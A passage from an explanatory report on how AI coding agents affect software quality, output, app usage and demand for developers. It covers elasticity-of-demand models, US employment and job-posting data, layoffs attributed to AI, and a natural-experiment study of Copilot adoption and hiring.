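The company records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But those measures would miss faults that take months to surface and code that is slowly becoming harder to work on.

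*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of slow damage by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Commits rose by 55 per cent in the first month and 15 per cent in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and a measure of code complexity rose by 42 per cent, and both increases lasted.

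Much of the extra complexity arose because the projects had grown. Compared with projects of similar size and pace, the Cursor projects were about 9 per cent more complex. Complexity does slow later work, but by these estimates it would have needed to rise roughly threefold to cancel the speed gain. Hao He and colleagues think the gain more likely faded because many developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. If so, it reflects the state of Cursor in early 2025 as much as the lasting effect of agents.

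Later evidence suggests that the choice of agent matters a good deal. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests for 90 days after merging. Five commercial agents had opened most of them, and people working on the same projects had opened about 4,000. On several measures of quality and upkeep, the agents differed more from one another than from people.

### More projects and packages

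The rise in output is large enough to show up in GitHub's totals. Merged pull requests and new public projects both climbed above their 2019–2024 trend from early 2025, and pull requests rose further above it, as Demirer and colleagues' model would predict. Malo and colleagues found that developers uploaded code to public projects 80 per cent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a usual annual increase of 15 per cent. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that developers' contributions to public projects in economies other than their own grew by 16 per cent in that quarter, the second-fastest rise since 2020.

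Coding agents account for a growing share of the new code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 GitHub projects had used coding agents by February 2026. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year before. This count misses AI-assisted commits by the many developers who don't credit their tools, and it can include the same commit more than once when projects are copied.

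Packages come closer to finished products. A package is code that its author publishes in a registry so that other programs can use it. On PyPI, the registry for the Python language, the number of new packages grew by 26 per cent a year before ChatGPT appeared, by 1 per cent a year between then and early 2025, and by 23 per cent a year after coding agents arrived. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the rates for the same periods were 39, 19 and 123 per cent. Growth also sped up on the RubyGems and Packagist registries.

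Spam does not seem to explain all of the acceleration, which remains when Malo and colleagues count only PyPI projects that issued a second release within 90 days and Rust packages with more than one version. But growth picked up at different times in different registries, and changes in registry policy may have contributed.

A doubling of new Rust packages is compatible with 30 per cent more releases per developer because the two figures measure different things. A new package can be tiny, whereas a release often comes from an established project with users to protect. Registry totals also include newcomers, while Demirer and colleagues studied people who were already writing code before they adopted AI. GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the quarterly average for 2023 and 2024.

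The Craft suite shows that a large amount of code can still be far from a finished product. In 12 days of public development, its contributors and their agents produced 12 programs modelled on products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD, with a total of 2.6 million lines of code and almost 31,000 test functions. Yet according to the project's own plans, the typical program was only 50 per cent ready for real work.

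### More apps, but no more use

Software also has to reach people who want it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in four marketplaces up to May 2026 and added up how much each month's releases were used in their first three months. They measured use by ratings in Apple's store and by downloads in the Google and Chrome stores.

| Marketplace | New products a month | Total early use | Newcomers with almost no audience |
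|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 | Flat | From 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | From 42,000 to about 60,000 | Flat | Small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | From 5,000 to about 13,000 | Falling, as before | From 18% to 31% |

SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no clear increase in new products and no rise in use. AI probably did not cause all of the increase on other platforms. New Chrome extensions began to multiply in 2024, before agents were in wide use, and Google Play is recovering from a long decline.

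One explanation for the flat use is that the new apps are low quality. Agents make it easy to publish an app, but someone still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Easier coding may also tempt people to publish ideas that were not worth the effort before. The other explanation is that people are slow to discover new apps. They have limited time and mostly find apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, so twice as many apps may compete for the same attention.

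Demirer and colleagues also considered whether people might be switching to apps that suit them better, which would benefit them without raising total use. They reject this explanation because a growing share of new apps finds almost no audience. But the number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls. If Apple's store went from 50,000 to 100,000 new apps a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Some users may have gained from the wider choice, even though most of the additional apps went almost unnoticed.

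Public marketplaces also leave out the programs that companies write for their own staff, which may be intended for only ten people. For consumer apps, a longer record should help separate the two explanations, because good apps that are slow to be discovered should gain users in their second year and poor ones should not. Most apps written with agents had not been on sale that long when the data ended.

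## When cheaper software raises or lowers the demand for developers

If each developer can produce more software, companies need fewer developers to produce the same amount. But people also buy or commission more software when it is cheaper. Whether companies employ more developers or fewer depends mainly on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly purchases respond to price.

### The basic result

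Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition from a simple model. Applied to software, it assumes that developers are the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to cost. If w is a developer's wage and A is output per developer, the price of a unit of software is

p = w/A

The number of developers, L, is the quantity that people demand at that price divided by output per developer:

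L = D(p)/A

If the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, the quantity demanded rises in proportion to A^ε. Dividing by A gives the result:

L is proportional to A^(ε − 1)

Suppose coding agents raise output per developer by 50 per cent, so the price of software falls by a third. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, purchases rise by 22 per cent and companies need 18 per cent fewer developers (1.22/1.5 = 0.82). At an elasticity of 1, purchases rise by 50 per cent and employment does not change. At 1.5, purchases rise by 84 per cent and employment rises by 22 per cent.

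The result depends on vendors passing on their savings. If they kept prices unchanged, customers would have no reason to buy more, and the same productivity gain would cut employment by a third. The formula also assumes fixed wages. If companies competed for scarce developers, wages would rise and reduce the gain in jobs.

### When developers are only part of the cost

Software companies also pay for hosting, sales and support. If developers account for half of the cost, a 1 per cent rise in output per developer lowers the price by only about 0.5 per cent. Purchases still have to rise by 1 per cent to keep the same number of developers busy, so the break-even elasticity is 2. For small gains, it is 1/s, where s is developers' share of cost.

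For in-house software, it is realistic to assume that developers' wages make up half the total cost. US statisticians estimate that cost at about twice the wages of the people who write the software, according to Fleming (2024), *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*. The table shows how the same 50 per cent gain in output per developer would change employment if the other costs per unit of software stayed the same.

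| Elasticity of demand | Developers are the whole cost | Developers are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −27% |
| 1 | 0% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −12% |
| 2 | +50% | −4% |
| 3 | +125% | +15% |

At an elasticity of 2, employment falls slightly in the last column because a 50 per cent gain in productivity is large enough to noticeably reduce developers' share of the cost. As that share shrinks, each further gain lowers the price by less.

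### AI as a separate input

AI makes developers more productive, but it is also something companies buy, and they can buy more of it when its price falls. If AI makes up 20 per cent of the cost of software and its price falls by 10 per cent, the cost of software falls by about 2 per cent. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5, software purchases then rise by 3 per cent, which raises the need for developers. But companies also use more AI and fewer developers for each unit of software. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and developers is 0.5, developers per unit fall by 1 per cent and total employment rises by about 2 per cent. If that elasticity is 3, developers per unit fall by 6 per cent and total employment falls by about 3 per cent.

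A fall in the price of AI affects developer employment in two ways, known in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare as the scale effect and the substitution effect. The scale effect raises employment because software becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. The substitution effect lowers employment because firms use AI in place of developers. Employment rises only if the elasticity of demand for software exceeds the elasticity of substitution between AI and developers.

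*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) illustrates substitution with a firm that writes reports. The firm starts with ten units each of technology and human work and produces ten reports. Doubling the power of the technology raises output to 13.3 reports if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and to 14.8 if it is 5. When the elasticity is higher, technology substitutes for human work more easily, so the firm gets more from the technology without hiring anyone, but it can also more easily manage with fewer people.

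In the basic model, AI reduces the developer time that each unit of software needs, so employment rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. This model suits agents that take over developers' tasks. The second model suits a team that already uses agents and sees their price fall. In that case, employment can rise even when the elasticity of demand is below 1, as long as it exceeds the elasticity of substitution between AI and developers. If the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, cheaper AI barely reduces the developer time per unit, so even a small rise in purchases creates jobs.

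Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of 0.25 would make the second condition easy to meet. But this measures how easily extra code replaces the human work that follows, such as review. Agents replace the work of writing code much more easily, so the elasticity for a developer's whole job is probably higher.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI competing directly with people for jobs. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs do. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rises by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI does about a third of the work in all three cases, but when demand is elastic enough, firms expand and people keep their jobs.

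All these models treat developers as interchangeable. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) points out that companies can also move tasks between roles and levels of seniority. Total employment could therefore stay the same while demand for some kinds of developer falls.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. This effect, known as the Jevons paradox, applies to software if coding agents reduce the developer time each program takes, yet companies use more developer time in total. In the basic model, that requires the price elasticity of demand for software to be above 1.

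People often use "Jevons paradox" for the weaker claim that cheaper code leads to more software. That claim requires only that the price elasticity of demand for software be above zero. If it is between zero and 1, companies produce more software with fewer developers.

Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, argues that companies lack good ideas more than they lack developers, and that one freelancer can now do the work of several. He also expects restaurant owners, coaches and teachers to build much of the new software themselves. If so, demand for software could be very elastic without creating jobs for professional developers.

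In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) do not expect a large shift of software development to amateurs. They note that the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL all raised hopes of such a shift. They think amateurs lack the judgement to make good decisions and answer for the results, and that easier coding does not change this. They concede that agents may change who does the work, and that today's engineers may not be the ones who adapt best.

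*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns against treating the Jevons paradox as a law. It concerns AI systems that evaluate work, but its conditions apply to software too. Use of software may hardly rise as it gets cheaper if organisations have few unmet needs, if the extra uses are worth little, or if the costs of integration and review outweigh the saving. Companies that sell tools to developers also have a reason to be optimistic about demand, as Willison (2026) points out about GitLab, whose share price had roughly halved in a year and whose income depends on the number of developer seats it sells.

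### How demand for cloth became satisfied

The elasticity of demand can change over time, as it did for cotton cloth. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, according to Bessen, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If production kept pace with consumption, the industry needed more than three times as many workers. Lower prices were not the only cause of the rise in consumption, because population and incomes also grew.

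Textile employment grew for over a century, until most people had as much cloth as they wanted. American makers of cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the later losses. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and he finds similar declines for steel and cars.

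This is because people value some uses of a product more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains may be worth buying only when cloth is cheap. Suppose the values of a product's possible uses are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. At a price of $900, people buy it for only 10 per cent of those uses. A 10 per cent cut, to $810, raises this to 19 per cent and nearly doubles sales. At $100, they already buy it for 90 per cent of uses, so a 10 per cent cut raises sales by only about 1 per cent.

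Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is nowhere near saturated. They contrast it with farming, where machines greatly reduced employment because people can eat only so much. A modern car already contains something like 100 million lines of code, and people are now making one-off tools that were never worth the cost before.

The flat use of new phone apps suggests that some markets are closer to saturation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas companies still have many processes that software could automate. This is plausible, but it means that we can't judge demand for business software from app store data, or demand for apps from the growth of business software.

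### Bessen's software series

Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that software is still in the growing phase that cloth once went through. Output per US developer rose by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year, so the number of developers increased. Since developers have become much more productive for decades without losing jobs overall, Bessen sees no reason why a further 50 per cent gain in productivity would reduce employment.

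The series is weaker evidence of elastic demand than it looks. Bessen calculates output per developer by dividing output by the number of developers, so output growing faster than output per developer means only that the number of developers grew. It does not show that lower prices caused the growth. Smartphones, cloud computing and rising incomes would have increased demand for software even if its price had stayed the same. Bessen also calls the acceleration since 2022 only suggestive, because it rests on three years of data.

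### How much depends on the price index

Statisticians measure software output by dividing spending on software by a price index, so any error in the index carries over to output per developer. Suppose spending grows by 7 per cent a year and the number of developers by 5 per cent. Output per developer then rises by about 4 per cent a year if prices fall by 2 per cent a year, and by about 9 per cent if they fall by 6.4 per cent.

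These two rates of decline are close to real estimates. The official US index fell by 2.0 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, but Fleming estimates that the true fall was 6.4 per cent. The gap of 4.4 points is about twice the acceleration that Bessen found. Bessen cites Fleming's work as showing comparable price declines, but a different index could still change Bessen's results considerably. An equal error in every year would change both of Bessen's growth rates but not the acceleration, while an error that grew or shrank around 2022 could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

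Official price statistics may miss some of the gains from coding agents. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), the price index for in-house and custom software depends partly on programmers' wages, with an adjustment based mainly on a general measure of productivity. If agents doubled what programmers produced for the same wage, the index might reflect little of the change.

The price index for packaged software has a different problem. When a new version adds major features, government statisticians value the improvement by asking the vendor how much the features cost to develop. If agents cut the cost of a feature from $1 million to $100,000, the statisticians would count only a tenth as much improvement, even if customers valued the feature just as highly. The official survey also began to include subscription software with a 2022 revision of industry categories, close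 to the break between Bessen's two periods.

Changing the index would change how much of the growth people attribute to productivity, and so the apparent elasticity of demand, but not how many developers companies employ or how much customers spend. In the invented example above, dividing output growth by the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 4.6 with the slower price decline and 2.2 with the faster one. Both overestimate the response to price if anything else was raising demand.

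### Demand may respond slowly

Output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year before 2022, and at that rate it takes about 11 years to rise by 50 per cent. If agents deliver the same gain in two or three years, customers will have much less time to find new uses for software. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, think cheaper coding is more likely to raise employment in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Employment could therefore fall at first and recover later.

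Beck points out that customers also have a reason to delay buying programs if prices are going to fall. Suppose a program costs $100,000, would save a company $30,000 a year, and will probably be 40 per cent cheaper in a year. If the company waits until then, it gives up $30,000 in benefits but will probably save $40,000 on the price, so it should wait.

Beck thinks falling prices often have the opposite effect, because people try things immediately when experiments cost almost nothing. The same arithmetic supports this. Once the program costs $50,000, another 40 per cent fall would save only $20,000, so the company should build it now. Slow price declines also give little reason to wait. When packaged software was getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year, waiting made sense only for programs whose first-year benefits were worth less than a tenth of their price. Waiting is therefore most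 likely for large projects during a period of rapid progress, and the present may well be such a period.

### Can agents decide and deliver?

The effect on jobs also depends on how much of a developer's work agents can take over. Narayanan and Kapoor divide this work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan by designing and writing the software, and delivering the result, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. They think AI has already compressed execution so far that making it instant and perfect would make only a small further difference.

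Narayanan and Kapoor expect deciding what to build to resist automation because it means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They expect AI to take over some of these decisions, but competitors can then automate the same ones, so companies will need people to find an advantage elsewhere. Delivering software also requires people who can answer for failures. They consider current AI too unreliable for teams to release critical software without fully testing and understanding it. Even if AI became reliable, they argue, society could still use law and professional norms to keep people responsible.

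Some evidence suggests that agents also create new work for people. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes research by Annie Vella in which 158 software engineers reported a shift from creating software to directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Narayanan was showing audiences a picture of a hamburger in which the patty, representing execution, had shrunk, while the two halves of the bun, representing deciding and delivering, had grown. Narayanan was thus claiming that deciding and delivering have grown, not just that they resist automation.

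However, agents are already doing parts of the delivery layer. Osmani's *Own the Outer Loop* assigns agents to investigate tasks, write code, test it and report the results, while people decide, verify and approve. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) recommends settling a product's purpose and quality standards at the start, then concentrating human review where it is most needed. Some companies have already reduced human review, including the subscription software company and GitHub's Copilot team described earlier.

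Employment depends less on whether a person remains responsible for software than on how much software one person can be responsible for. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting. But a site with a crane needs far fewer people to lift the same amount of steel.

Suppose writing code takes 16 per cent of developers' time, as in the industry surveys cited earlier, and agents eliminate all of it. Output per developer then rises by 19 per cent. Under the basic formula, employment falls by 8 per cent if the demand elasticity is 0.5 or rises by 9 per cent if it is 1.5. If agents also halve the time spent on all other work, output per developer rises by 138 per cent, and employment falls by 35 per cent at the lower elasticity or rises by 54 per cent at the higher one.

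If deciding and delivering are hard to automate, agents can neither eliminate many jobs nor make finished software much cheaper, which limits the growth in demand that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Employment would rise substantially only if agents also saved a good deal of time on deciding and delivering, and customers responded by buying much more software.

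## How many software developers are employed

The United States has more software developers than it did when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the wider group of people who write code at work has grown much more slowly since then. AI is one of several plausible reasons.

About 2.5 million Americans worked as software developers in February 2026, according to Bessen. That was a record, and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports only 1.69 million for May 2025.

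### Why the counts differ

The higher figure comes from a monthly survey of households and the lower one from a survey of employers. Monthly payroll figures are more recent than either, but they count everyone who works in an industry, whatever their job.

| Count | Latest date | Number | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | February 2026 | 2.5 million | Developers, including the self-employed |
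| Employer survey | May 2025 | 1.69 million | Developers who are employees |
| Software publishers' payrolls | August 2026 | 0.65 million | All staff, including sales and support |
| Information industry payrolls | November 2026 | 2.74 million | All staff in software publishing, film, broadcasting, telecoms and related fields |

Much of the gap between the two counts of developers probably comes from differences in how workers are classified. In the household survey, people describe their job and duties, and analysts choose an occupation based on these descriptions, which can be vague. Crane and Soto quote answers such as "sales" and "public and congressional affairs" from people whom analysts had classed as software developers in a similar survey. Employers report occupations from their own records, and the Bureau lists programmers, testers, web developers and web designers separately. Adding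 these groups brings the employer count to 2.15 million.

The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed, but this seems to matter less. The 2025 total in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* includes them and is only about 30,000 higher.

Both counts have grown since 2022. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. The employer survey is slow to reflect changes, though, because it pools responses from November 2022 to May 2025. If companies had started to employ a smaller proportion of developers in early 2025, the survey would have shown only part of the change.

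Developers' average pay rose by 11 per cent, from $132,930 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 survey to $148,100 in its 2025 survey. Average pay across all occupations rose by 13 per cent.

The payroll figures look worse, but they cover whole industries rather than developers alone. The information industry, which includes film studios and phone companies, lost 109,000 jobs, or almost 4 per cent, in the year to November 2026, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). Software publishers are also in that industry, but they employ only about 10 per cent of developers. Their employment in August 2026 was less than 2 per cent below its November 2022 peak, by Malo and colleagues' figures. Another 29 per cent of developers work in computer systems design, which is mostly contract work for other organisations and belongs to a different industry category.

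### Slower growth among coders

We cannot tell from a rising total how many developers there would have been without AI. Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, try to estimate this for a broader group they call coders. The group consists of the ten occupations for which programming is most important, as rated on a scale from 1 to 5 in a government database. These include programmers, software developers, web developers and database administrators, as well as some physicists and mathematicians. The ten occupations made up 3.7 per cent of US employment in 2022, or about 5.7 million people.

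The database has no programming rating for software developers, the largest occupation in the group. An estimate based on the database's list of developers' tasks was only 2.28, which would have excluded them. Crane and Soto overrode the estimate after reading how developers describe their own work, which often includes writing code.

Growth in the number of coders fell from about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT to about 1 per cent afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, it fell from about 6 per cent to roughly zero.

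Some of this slowdown could have happened because the industries that employ coders were having a bad time. To allow for that, Crane and Soto work out how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with the other jobs in the same industries:

expected growth = sum over industries of (share of coders in the industry × growth of its other jobs)

Suppose 60 per cent of coders work in consulting, where other jobs grow by 5 per cent, and 40 per cent work in banking, where other jobs shrink by 1 per cent. If coding jobs grew at the same rate as other jobs in each industry, the number of coders would rise by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1, or 2.6 per cent. If it rises by 1 per cent instead, the shortfall is 1.6 percentage points. A fall in demand for a bank's services should affect coders and their colleagues alike, so a shortfall suggests a cause specific to coding.

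After ChatGPT's release, coder employment growth relative to this benchmark was 3.2 points a year lower than before. Weaker industries therefore explain only about 0.7 points of the 3.9-point slowdown.

Coder employment can therefore grow and still be lower than it would have been. Starting from 5.74 million, growth of 1 per cent a year for three years gives 5.91 million, while growth of 4 per cent gives 6.45 million. At the slower rate, the number of coders rises by about 170,000 but ends up about 540,000 lower than at the faster rate. Crane and Soto's rough calculation gives a shortfall of 500,000. They do not take this to mean that 500,000 people lost their jobs, because most of those who would have become coders presumably found other work.

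The growth in developers does not fit easily with these results. Bessen's figures imply that the number of developers rose by nearly a fifth, while the number of all coders rose by only about 3 per cent. If the two series are comparable, the other coding occupations must have lost around 200,000 people, some of whom may have moved into jobs titled "developer". Crane and Soto find a similar slowdown when they exclude developers, so their result is not good evidence that developers have fared badly.

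The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. That is only about 1 per cent a year, the same rate at which the number of coders has grown since ChatGPT was released.

### How far to trust the 3-point estimate

The slowdown remained when Crane and Soto dropped the pandemic months, all of 2022 and 2023, or the computer systems design industry. They ran the same test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent slowdown. The estimate is more sensitive to who counts as a coder. When they made the group of coders about 25 per cent larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

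The timing is ambiguous too. Coders fell clearly behind the benchmark only from mid-2024, when AI tools had become much better at coding. But a formal test for sudden changes in the trend dates the change to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test does not separate the end of the pandemic from the later slowdown.

More fundamentally, the method cannot detect jobs that a technology creates by making a whole industry grow. Crane and Soto tried it on American bank tellers, whose numbers were roughly flat after 1980 as cash machines spread. The method shows a large negative shock, because tellers became a much smaller share of bank staff. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and still needed tellers. Coding agents could similarly reduce the share of coders in each software company while helping the companies expand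 (see "When cheaper software raises or lowers the demand for developers"), and the method would record only the reduction.

The household survey's count of coders also gives little information about self-employment. The survey treats freelancers as employed even in a week when they have only a few hours of work. If a company replaced its staff developers with freelancers who were often idle, the count would not change.

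### Job postings

Job advertisements have fallen far more than employment. Malo and colleagues use an index of US software developer postings from the jobs site Indeed, which is set to 100 for February 2020. The index was 233.9 in February 2022, 142.5 when ChatGPT came out and 78.3 in October 2026. Postings have risen by 16 per cent since January 2025, which implies a low of about 67.5.

The index of postings fell by 91 points (39 per cent) before ChatGPT and by another 75 points (53 per cent of what remained) afterwards. People often argue that AI did not cause the fall, since more than half of the points were lost before ChatGPT. The early fall shows that something other than ChatGPT was reducing demand for developers in 2022, but AI may still have contributed to the later fall, which was larger in percentage terms.

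Employment can keep growing while job postings fall sharply, because companies advertise mainly to replace people who leave. Suppose a company with 100 developers loses 20 in a year and wants to add 5, so it advertises 25 jobs. If only 8 leave the next year and it wants to add 1, it advertises 9 jobs, 64 per cent fewer, even though it is still growing.

The recovery has been uneven. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that senior and AI-related jobs led a 15 per cent rise in US listings (see "Whom firms hire after adopting coding tools"). *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford University's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that developer postings still grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026. This growth would be surprising if agents were already replacing developers on a large scale.

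### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Companies pay developers now for products that will earn money later, and higher rates make those earnings worth less today. A million dollars due in five years is worth about $906,000 today at an interest rate of 2 per cent, but only $784,000 at 5 per cent. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT was released.

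Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Employment at software publishers grew by more than 10 per cent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that by 2025, employment in the industries with the most coders was roughly in line with its pre-pandemic trend. The weakness since 2022 could therefore be a correction after the earlier hiring.

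Tax rules also changed. From 2022, US companies had to spread deductions for domestic research and development, which normally includes developers' pay, over five years. A company that earns $1 million and spends it all on developers makes no profit, but under this rule it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year. It would pay the 21 per cent federal tax on at least $800,000, which comes to at least $168,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025. Crane and Soto cite two studies that disagree about the rule's effect. One found that companies cut research spending, while the other, which used a broader sample, found no cut in companies' internal research.

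These explanations fit the fall in postings during 2022. They are less convincing for the shortfall that Crane and Soto measure, because interest rates and general over-hiring should affect a company's coders and its other staff similarly. Over-hiring could explain the shortfall if companies had hired too many coders in particular, but coder employment in late 2022 had only returned to its pre-pandemic trend. The tax rule is a better candidate because it raised the cost of developers specifically. But the shortfall also appears in industries that employ few coders, where the rule probably mattered less.

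AI is probably responsible for some of the slowdown since 2024 and for little of what happened in 2022, but I don't think this evidence is strong enough to put a number on its share.

Researchers can also compare workers who use AI with workers in the same economy who do not, since interest rates and taxes affect both groups. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked workers' use of AI to employment records. According to SIEPR, AI had changed how people divided their time between tasks, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. The study covers many occupations besides software, and it describes the period before coding agents, so it is better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

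### Freelance marketplaces

Freelance work could react to AI sooner than employment, because a customer who no longer needs a freelancer can stop ordering. Malo and colleagues collected the latest quarterly results of Fiverr and Upwork, two websites where customers hire freelancers for programming, design, writing and other jobs.

| Change from a year earlier | Fiverr | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Active customers | −21.9% | −4.1% |
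| Business on the marketplace | −15.5% (revenue) | −3.6% (value of work) |

Fiverr's managers blamed AI for some of the fall, particularly in work that is easy to automate. They also reported that the remaining customers were each spending more, which is consistent with small, simple jobs disappearing first. Upwork reported growing demand for AI-related work.

Neither company's total separates software from other work, so the fall could be mostly in writing or design. Customers who stopped placing orders might have used AI instead, hired someone through another site or dropped the project. The figures are a reasonable warning about small freelance jobs in general, but they are weak evidence of how many developers have work.

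### Layoffs blamed on AI

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made it possible to work with "smaller and flatter teams" and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI was mainly a convenient excuse for Block's job cuts. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. One of its data scientists, who turned down a large raise to stay, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. They make a similar case about Snap, which blamed AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the decision to AI, but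 Intuit's chief executive denied any connection.

Companies have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and hiring freezes. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 per cent of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining these decisions because it sounded better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers.

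The New York figure is probably too low, since a company gains nothing by ticking the box. Financial pressure and AI can also both contribute to the same job cuts. A company that needs to save money may cut more deeply if it believes AI will make up for the lost staff. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent said their organisations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 per cent said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that executives easily believe stories about AI. But AI is still part of the cause when a company cuts jobs because of a mistaken forecast of what AI will do. SIEPR adds that some companies cut staff to free up cash to invest in AI.

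Even if AI had caused all 8,000 layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit, and everyone laid off had been a developer, they would amount to about 0.3 per cent of the developers in the household survey. A larger effect is more likely to come from jobs that companies never advertise. Human resources executives told researchers that AI mostly leads companies to merge roles and avoid hiring, which would slow employment growth without layoff announcements.

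## Whom firms hire after adopting coding tools

Large companies that adopted GitHub Copilot in its first years hired fewer technical workers as a result, and the drop seems to have been largest among junior software engineers. People already in these jobs left at about the same rate as before. The strongest evidence comes from Raymond and Dillon, who followed 5,425 customers of GitHub Enterprise, a version of GitHub for large organisations.

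### A natural experiment from contract dates

Companies that later adopted Copilot were already growing faster than other companies before it was on sale. Between 2021 and 2022, they expanded their software engineering staff by 15.6 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent at the other companies. This may explain why a simple comparison gives the opposite result, with adopters ending up with 1.8 per cent more software engineers than would be expected from the trend at other companies.

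Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews, which led some companies to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Large companies let their staff use only approved software, and a scheduled review of the GitHub contract gave GitHub an opportunity to sell them Copilot. The review dates were already fixed when the corporate version of Copilot came out in January 2023. If one company had a review in February and a similar company had one in November, the first got an earlier chance to buy Copilot only because of its review date.

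A review raised the share of companies using Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points. Hiring for technical jobs, which include data and security work as well as software engineering, was then about 8 per cent lower than it would have been (0.087 on the logarithmic scale the researchers use). If Copilot explains this, the whole fall must have come from the fifth of companies that adopted it because of the review:

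effect at those companies = −0.087 / 0.193 = −0.45

On a logarithmic scale, −0.45 means a fall of 36 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 per cent, so the result is much better evidence that hiring fell than of how far it fell. The interval is wide partly because dividing by 0.193 multiplies any error in the hiring figure by about five.

The 36 per cent figure applies only to companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. Companies that would have bought it anyway may have responded differently, as may the 38 per cent of the sample that had not bought it by June 2025. The study does not cover small firms, since the average company in it had about 8,300 employees.

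The method also assumes that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. As a check, Raymond and Dillon looked at accountants and financial analysts, whose work generative AI can also do but Copilot cannot. Hiring for those jobs did not change after a review, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. The check does less to rule out the possibility that companies bought other development tools at the same time.

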